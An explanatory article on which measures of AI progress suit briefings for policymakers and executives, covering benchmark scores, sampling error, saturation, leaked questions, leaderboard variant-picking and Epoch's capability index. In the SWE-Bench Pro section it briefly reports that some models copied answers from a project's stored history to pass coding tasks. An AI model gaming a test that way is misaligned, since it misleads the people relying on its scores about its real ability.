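# Which measures of AI progress to use when briefing policymakers and executives

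## What a measure of AI progress is and what a briefing needs from it

A measure of AI progress is a number that people follow over time to judge how capable AI is becoming or how much it is changing the world. Measures in use include test scores, indices that combine many tests, the amount of computation used to train a system, the length of task a system can finish, the price of a finished task, and the money that AI earns or saves. A briefing for a minister, a legislature or a company board has room for only a few of these. Because there is no standard unit of AI capability, the choice of measures strongly affects what the audience will believe about AI progress.

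Some widely shared pictures of AI progress contain no measure. In early August 2026 Elon Musk posted a bar chart on X with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". The bars ran from July 2023 to July 2026 and grew taller over time, but the chart had no vertical axis, so a reader could not tell what they counted. Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, traced it to a nearly identical chart from the investor Paul Graham, who suggested that it showed the revenue of a company he did not name. A partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital nevertheless responded to Musk's version by lamenting that many close friends "don't understand this yet". If Graham is right, the chart shows only one firm's revenue. Without an axis, readers also cannot check that the bars start from zero, so they cannot tell whether a bar twice as tall stands for twice as much.

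### From inputs to effects

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a web browser, and may take many steps towards a goal.

Measures of AI progress can be placed along a chain from inputs to effects. Money and computation produce a model with certain abilities, which testers can test. People then use the model, and that use has good or bad effects.

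The inputs are spending, in dollars, and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each operation is one FLOP, the unit of compute. A model also uses compute while it works on a task. People often count this test-time compute in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. Models read and write in tokens, and companies bill their customers by the token.

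Pretraining loss lies between the inputs and the abilities. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards to do tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

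Tests of ability are in the middle of the chain. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task at which an AI succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. Cost per solved task, which connects ability back to an input, is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. A system that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds one time in four therefore costs $8 per solved task.

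The effects come next in the chain: work done, revenue and harm. An uplift study is an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without AI help. It comes just before the effects because it tests people and the model together, but under controlled conditions.

Each link only partly determines the next, so a single input figure is not enough. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that improvements in pretraining loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But Lorica also reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 127 and 149 on a capability index although their pretraining loss was roughly the same. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. A similar gap can exist between capabilities and their effects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that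 public benchmarks reveal a lot about what the company's systems can do, but argues that they cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development itself. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies.

That last effect also feeds back into the start of the chain, because AI that does AI research helps produce the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide up their compute. Compute is an input, and AI's share of the research is an effect. Oversight is outside the chain because it concerns control rather than capability, but a briefing on risk may still need to cover it.

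### What the scale allows one to say

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) separates quantities read off an instrument, such as energy use, from those inferred from behaviour. Capability has to be inferred, so it is important to ask what sort of scale the resulting number is on.

Statisticians distinguish ordinal, interval and ratio scales. Places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only order. They show who won but not by how much. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, which has equal steps but no true zero. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, and 68 is not twice 50. Length is a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, whether they are measured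 in metres or inches. The general test is whether a statement stays true after switching to an equally good scale. "Twice as much" passes this test only on scales where zero means none of the quantity being measured.

In Perrier's classification, a leaderboard of models is an ordinal scale. An ability score that researchers fit to test results could be an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero. Training time and energy use are ratio scales. The equal steps of a fitted score are open to dispute. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites work in test theory which points out that stretching or squeezing such a scale gives an equally valid model, as long as the order stays the same.

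"Twice as capable" makes sense only on a ratio scale, but a ratio scale isn't enough. A benchmark score has a true zero, so 40% is twice 20%, but a doubled score doesn't necessarily mean doubled capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the example of two people who get 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. It would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better at maths. By contrast, someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time measures very nearly what people mean by speed. Lewis describes two hops, from the number to what the test measured and from there to what one cares about. These hops usually preserve the order of scores, but they preserve ratios only if both are almost exact.

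Time horizon, for example, is measured in minutes, which have a true zero, but that doesn't make capability proportional to minutes. The 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes, and that of Opus 4.6 was 719. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to minutes, this one version step would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

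The scale affects the shape of a trend as well as the size of a gap. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses chess as an example. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating. Elo is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Some papers use the Elo trend to conclude that progress in chess is merely linear. Both charts are correct, but an audience that sees only the Elo chart will probably form a very different idea of where things are heading from one that sees only the odds.

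*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* advises using ordinary benchmark scores to rank models loosely and to note milestones, such as whether any model can do a given task yet. Claims that models are "more than halfway" to superhuman skill, or that progress is slowing, need a unit with some natural meaning, so that ten points near the bottom of the scale represent about as much as ten points near the top. The post is less concerned about tests that sample real work in a principled way. This seems right, since a score of 50% on a representative set of tasks means that the model can do about half of the tasks the set represents.

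### Saturation, cherry-picking and compounding

A number on a sound scale can still mislead, and three ways of going wrong come up often enough to need names.

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce research results. The systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. After saturation, the line on a chart of scores stays flat even if models keep improving, so a non-expert could easily mistake it for a halt in progress.

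Cherry-picking means choosing the test, setting, date or comparison that gives the wanted result. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined trends on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. A speaker who wants to keep the audience calm can show only the fourth and still use accurate figures. A speaker can also choose a measure that makes the acceleration look larger or smaller. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration during 2024 of 90% on the capability index and 40% on time horizon.

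Compounding is growth by a constant factor per period, as with interest on a debt. Its pace is often given as a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. A small error in the rate becomes a large error in the projection. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* works through a hypothetical in which time horizon starts at 87 hours and doubles every month. After seven months it reaches 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The author thinks this unlikely, though not impossible. If time horizon instead doubles every two months, it reaches about 980 hours over the same period, or roughly half a year of full-time work. The two projections differ by a factor of eleven, but a few months of data may not be enough to distinguish the two rates.

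### Decisions, and questions to put to a number

What a briefing needs from a measure depends on the decision it serves. Four decisions are typical.

A legislature may want to set a legal trigger, a level above which a developer has to notify the government, run tests or stop. The number should come out the same whoever calculates it, and developers should not be able to dodge it easily, but this is hard to arrange. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common voluntary limits using pretraining loss along with other measurements. He conceded that companies' loss figures are difficult to compare, that loss is far removed from tests one could act on, that it misses advances outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,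 add that developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, though it would presumably look worse at predicting ordinary text.

A ministry preparing for misuse has the narrower concern of what a particular sort of person could do with a model that they could not do without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which novices attempt simulated core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, and assessors compare their success rates. Some developers also specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. A general score can inform the ministry's preparations only if there is reason to think it correlates with the specific ability.

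A firm buying a system wants to know its price and how often it makes errors on the firm's own tasks. Score gains of the same size can differ greatly in value to the firm. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, for instance because nobody has to check the output. Staffing plans look years ahead and depend on both what the models can do and how quickly the organisation changes its habits.

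In each case the same questions are worth putting to any number on offer:

1. What is the unit? If nobody can say what one more of it amounts to, the number supports a ranking at best. Musk's chart fails at this point.

2. Is there room left at the top? METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic reports was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A briefing that drops the words "at least" turns a lower bound into an estimate.

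3. Who chose the settings? Scores depend on how much money, time or computation the tester allows. METR cites the case of AlphaCode, an early system for writing programs, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A tester may have good reasons for a limit. The UK's AI Security Institute capped one set of tests at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon. But the result then describes the models under that cap.

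4. How late does it arrive? A developer can work out training compute before training is over, while test scores have to wait for a model to test. Data on use and economic impact come later still and are harder to collect, though *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* rates them as generally more meaningful. Figures from inside a company may not arrive at all unless it decides to publish them.

5. Does it bear on the decision? This is a question about validity, the degree to which a number measures what people take it to measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) offers a checklist for one such measure, and it includes asking whether the tasks are representative of real ones, so that solving them makes an AI capable in the sense one wants. The answer can change with the audience. A large and well-measured rise in scores on competition mathematics might matter a great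 deal to a science ministry, and hardly at all to a hospital choosing software for its patient records.

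## Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model got right. It also depends on many choices made by the people who wrote the test and the people who ran it.

### How a score comes about

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem report from one of 12 open-source software projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the problem was fixed, and has to write its own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that hidden tests grade the result. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others check that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

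The tester still has a lot to decide. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* documents one complete setup. Epoch gives the model a prompt describing the problem, the tools and the token budget, with an instruction not to change the tests. The model can run commands and edit files but has no internet access. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, so its scores are percentages of the remaining 484. After Epoch upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores on the same tasks rose significantly.

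Scores can depend heavily on the agent software, which testers call the scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The connection to the model can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on another agent benchmark between two ways of connecting to its model.

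A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how they are counted. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If the tester allows five independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the expected score is about 83%, because the chance of failing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the tester instead averages the scores from five runs, the expected score stays at 30%, but the result is steadier than that of a single run. A footnote that mentions "five runs" could refer to either method.

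### Ten points early and ten points late

Even if the recipe never changes, equal gains in score are not necessarily equal gains in ability. This is the Y-axis problem. For example, a mathematics benchmark might have 100 questions, 40 of which need the same trick, while the other 60 each need a different technique. A model that learns the trick gains 40 points, and a later model that learns ten new techniques gains 10. The chart shows a leap and then a slowdown because of the choice of questions, although the later model arguably learned more.

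A five-point gain removes a larger share of errors when the score is already high. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, from 10 in 100 to 5 in 100, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Whether this matters depends on the use. An office that puts 1,000 separate forms a day through the system has 50 fewer mistakes to correct in either case. But if a job consists of ten steps in a row and every step has to be right, the first improvement raises the chance of completing the job correctly from 35% to 60%, while the second leaves it below 1%.

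### Sampling error

The halving of errors may also be due to chance. The questions on a test are a sample of all the questions it could have included, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a score p on n questions, the usual estimate of the standard error (the typical size of this random variation) is √(p(1−p)/n). At 90% on 200 questions, this is 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, so the result is 90% plus or minus about 4 points.

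If a new model scores 95% on the same 200 questions, the five-point gap has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The gap is therefore 1.9 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. A headline could say that the new model makes half as many errors when the difference is due to chance. Comparing the models question by question can give a more precise answer, but briefing writers rarely have the data. A test needs about 3,500 questions to reduce the margin of error to one point for a score near 90%.

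Well-known benchmarks often have few questions. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, has 198. When Epoch AI ran one model on it with different prompts and settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but not the effect of which questions happen to be on the test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

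### Saturation and faulty questions

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart given sampling error and are near the highest score the test seems to allow. If the top scores are bunched well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread them out again. The paper classes 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

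That count depends heavily on how the index treats the number of questions in a benchmark. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so a 500-question test counts as if it had about 22. Suppose the best model on such a test scores 80% and the fifth-best 73%. The index puts this benchmark in the "high" saturation class, but by the ordinary formula the gap is 2.6 standard errors, enough to tell the two models apart. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five. The benchmarks' order from least to most saturated changed much less, so the order is probably more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

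Faulty questions can make the highest achievable score well below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress was so slow. Engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair failed unless the model happened to choose that name.

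If all 82 tasks are impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%. A non-expert who saw a score of 81% would naturally think a fifth of the test was still unsolved, when nearly all the tasks that can be solved fairly had been. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5–10% of tasks were faulty, but OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement.

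If every broken task were unsolvable, no model could have scored above about 70%. But some faults raise scores, because weak tests let incomplete repairs pass. Some models also copied the answer from the project's stored history. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark in its coding index for this reason in mid-June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that this change alone lifted OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

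Fixing a benchmark's errors can keep it useful for longer. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, after addressing errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Every model scored below 2% when the benchmark came out in November 2024. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the hardest tier of the new version. But that tier now has only 43 problems, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, and Fable 5 had only about five problems left to solve.

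Researchers can also look at how models solved a saturated test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used an AI judge to compare records of different models' work on tasks they had all solved, then used these comparisons to predict the models' ability on harder tasks. The predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that had only the saturated scores, but that baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their jump in ability is the kind of change a briefing would most need to report.

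### Leaked questions

OpenAI's other reason for retiring SWE-bench Verified was leakage, which researchers call contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which can easily include a public benchmark's questions and answers. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

To check for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce original repairs or details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini produced the repair, including the line numbers.

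Ordinary testing also showed signs of leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter not mentioned in the description, and in its written reasoning the model identified roughly which later release of the software had introduced it. Unstated requirements like this increase the effect of leakage, because a model that has memorized the original fix passes, while one that writes a correct fix without that memory may fail. Above the highest score a model could reach fairly, further gains on the benchmark are more likely to reflect memory or lucky guesses than skill.

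One check is to write new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues cite work in which scores fell significantly on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Keeping the questions private makes leakage less likely, but a private test can still saturate simply because models have mastered it. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private.

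### The best of 27

A developer can also get a flattering score by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested several unreleased variants there and could choose which one to publish. Meta had tested 27 shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

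Suppose all 27 variants were equally good, so their scores differed only by random error. If the errors are normally distributed, each variant has a 97.4% chance of scoring less than 1.95 standard errors above its true score. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.974 to the 27th power, or about 50%. So about half the time, the winner's score is at least 1.95 standard errors too high, and on average it is almost exactly two standard errors too high. The average is 0.6 standard errors for the best of two variants, 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.25 for the best of 50, so most of the inflation comes from the first few tries.

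This adds more points when there are fewer votes. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 27 would gain about 10. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, which would make the standard error about 10 points.

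LMArena replies that the two margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit ordinary noise by publishing only the higher score. LMArena's better argument is that votes keep coming in after a model's release, which reduces the part of its score that is due to luck. That correction comes too late for readers who see only the launch-day headline. LMArena has promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes have arrived, if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel.

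Real variants are not equally good, and LMArena considers it useful to help developers find their best one. This defence holds only if the public gets the winning variant, and Singh and colleagues found no rule that guarantees it. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. The paper's simulations deserve less weight than its experiment. The simulated gain is about 100 points for ten variants in one passage but about 50 points for 20 in another, and LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between variants arbitrarily.

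A company that runs 27 benchmarks and announces only the most impressive result benefits from chance in much the same way as a developer that picks its best score on a leaderboard.

### Whether the name fits the test

A score may not measure what the benchmark's name suggests, even if it is precise, free of leaks and honestly reported. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine how each of the 445 benchmarks in their review turned an idea such as "reasoning" into tasks and a scoring rule. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

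One of their examples is AIME, a school mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles harder arithmetic. The reviewers consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are more wary of treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. The review covers papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so it misses tests that companies publish on their own. Its individual percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately.

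*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used 53 models and 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. BBQ-accuracy, which developers use to measure social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

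### The case for benchmarks

A large part of the case for benchmarks is that a model's score on one test helps predict its scores on others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes scores as highly correlated even across different subjects, which is why researchers can combine them into an index. A board that learns only that a model is near the top in science can reasonably guess that it is also good at coding.

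How far to trust such a guess depends on why the scores rise together. Epoch AI suggests that there may be a general ability behind all the scores, a little like IQ in humans, or that companies may work on many subjects at once, for instance by buying training data for each. In the second case, the pattern could easily break down in a field that no developer has worked on. The correlations that Desai and colleagues found also come from a very mixed group of models. The largest open model was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. Large models tend to beat tiny ones at almost everything, so correlations across the whole group are less useful for choosing between two frontier models.

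Benchmarks also have practical advantages. A computer can grade thousands of answers at little cost. OpenAI's own alternative uses trained human graders and tasks written by professionals, and OpenAI calls it resource-intensive. Benchmark scores can be ready on the day a model comes out. If one tester runs every model the same way, the results are comparable across companies and over time.

Outsiders can also check benchmark results. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its independent runs and found them close. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points. Much of what is known about faulty and leaked questions comes from people who could inspect the tasks and answers. Outsiders usually can't do the same with a company's private estimate of how much time its AI saves.

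### What one score can tell a non-expert

A briefing can use scores to mark milestones and rank models roughly, but a ranking is reliable only if the same tester ran both models in the same way and the gap is larger than the margin of error. A briefing can also report a large change on an unchanged test. A rise from 23% to 80% on 731 tasks is far too large to be sampling error, though leaks and copied answers may account for part of it, and the briefing should say so.

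A score of 80% on a coding test does not mean AI is 80% of the way to replacing programmers. A lead of one or two points on a test of a few hundred questions is too small to justify choosing one supplier over another, and even a clear lead may not carry over to the buyer's own work.

A low score is weak evidence that a model can't do something, since a better scaffold or more attempts might raise it. This matters especially to a ministry concerned with misuse, because attackers may use a better scaffold or make more attempts than the tester did. If the ministry asks how a model did on a science test, a fair answer would be, "It got about 90% of 200 questions right, give or take 4 points. We don't know whether it had seen any of them before."

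## Indices that combine many benchmarks

New benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can show a long trend. Averaging several tests doesn't solve this, because models rarely take the same ones. A weak model that took only easy tests could have a higher average than a strong model that took only hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which resembles one that education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

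### The formula

Each AI model has one number, its ability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. The formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from these three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as ability moves away from that point.

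Suppose that two models have abilities of 143 and 157, and that they take three tests, each with a slope of 0.1.

| Test | Model at 143 | Model at 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 113) | 95% | 99% |
| Matching (difficulty 150) | 33% | 67% |
| Hard (difficulty 187) | 1% | 5% |

Judging by the easy test alone, progress would seem to have nearly stopped, while on the matching test scores would seem to have doubled. In the formula, all three rows show the same 14-point gain, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about four. On the matching test, for example, the odds go from 2 to 1 against to 2 to 1 in favour. So the index can keep rising after a test saturates, if it includes harder tests by then.

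Real slopes vary a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks: WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models would cover that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and about eleven months on ARC-AGI.

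A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that have no test in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the index's steady rise over time comes from the scores themselves.

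### The current score and the speed-up of 2024

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the top score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Extending that trend to mid-November 2026 gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, at the top of the 90% range.

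Progress was slower before the reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, which would make the later pace more than twice as fast. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data at April 2024 instead and found gains of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. The estimated speed-up depends on how the data is split.

The claim that progress sped up at all is better supported, though the first evidence for it was weak. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting sudden accelerations on simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking how well each predicted later scores. On the index, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, and a single straight line did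 worse. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the test could not determine the exact rate.

It is less clear how far the speed-up extends beyond mathematics and programming. The three measures on which Epoch found it draw mostly on those fields, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML results, showed no speed-up. Epoch suggests that this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. A speed-up would also be hard to detect on WeirdML because only about a year of its data predates the reasoning models.

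### No true zero

The scale of the index is a convention. The predicted scores would stay the same if Epoch added 50 to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty, or if it doubled all the abilities and difficulties and halved the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this scale. On the original paper's scale, which put zero at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande, the two models scored 2.65 and 1.81, a difference of 46%. The percentages depend on where each scale puts zero, which is arbitrary, so neither measures anything about the models. For the same reason, a chart of the index that starts at zero is no more accurate than one that starts at 100.

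Differences in points are more meaningful. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the equal steps come from the formula, and another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well while spacing the models somewhat differently. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a 4-point gap being twice as large as a 2-point gap.

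### What one number hides

Two models with the same index score can be good at different things. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had mostly done better on software tests than their general scores would predict, and worse on mathematics, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. Ho and colleagues noticed a similar split on GeoBench, a test that involves images: Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A firm that wants a system to read photographs of damaged goods could easily choose the wrong supplier if it relied on the index.

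Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics and software, but it scales each to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Readers comparing the two charts would expect to learn whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, but the indices can only show that a model is unusually strong in one field.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, a basic gap for a ministry worried about hacking. Epoch had to add 34 such tests to make a separate cyber index.

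### The choice of tests

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Scores must also fall between 0 and 1, which excludes leaderboards that rate models by wins and losses. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are far from covering all economically useful work. The index also depends on how tests are grouped, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect count it twice in the fit.

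A high score on the index does not guarantee good work in an office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their flattering results. Epoch reduces this problem by also using its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. This doesn't correct for developers training their models to do well on the tests.

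Scores also change when Epoch refits the index. In the data behind Epoch AI's first report of the speed-up, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026 GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. A briefing should take all its scores from the same day's version and not mix them with scores from Anthropic's version of the index, which, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, draws on internal tests as well as public ones.

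### A shortage of hard tests

The index needs tests that are difficult but not impossible for the best models, and these are running out. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and Fable 5 is now close to the maximum score, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

Near the top of a test, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimate of ability. With a slope of 0.1, the difference between 48% and 52% corresponds to 1.6 points on the index, while the difference between 95% and 99% corresponds to more than 16. A few faulty questions or lucky answers could account for the difference between 95% and 99%.

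The published ranges are wider for models near the top. In September 2026 the 90% range was about 3 points wide for OpenAI's o3 and more than 6 for Fable 5. This is partly because Epoch fixes the scale using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the ranges describe each model's position relative to those two, and o3 is much closer to GPT-5 than Fable 5 is. Still, the four highest-scoring models in that data were within 1.5 points of one another, so calling any of them the most capable model in the world would have been little better than a guess.

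### One ability or many improvements

Because scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, a single number summarizes them quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who looked for the main patterns in much the same data. The first pattern roughly matched the index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

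People disagree about whether the first pattern reflects one underlying ability or companies' separate work on each field. Epoch AI leaves the question open, and mentions that the underlying ability, if there is one, might largely be how much material a model can reason over before losing track of it. Both explanations predict a strong correlation, so finding one doesn't show which is right. They make different predictions about fields that no company has worked on.

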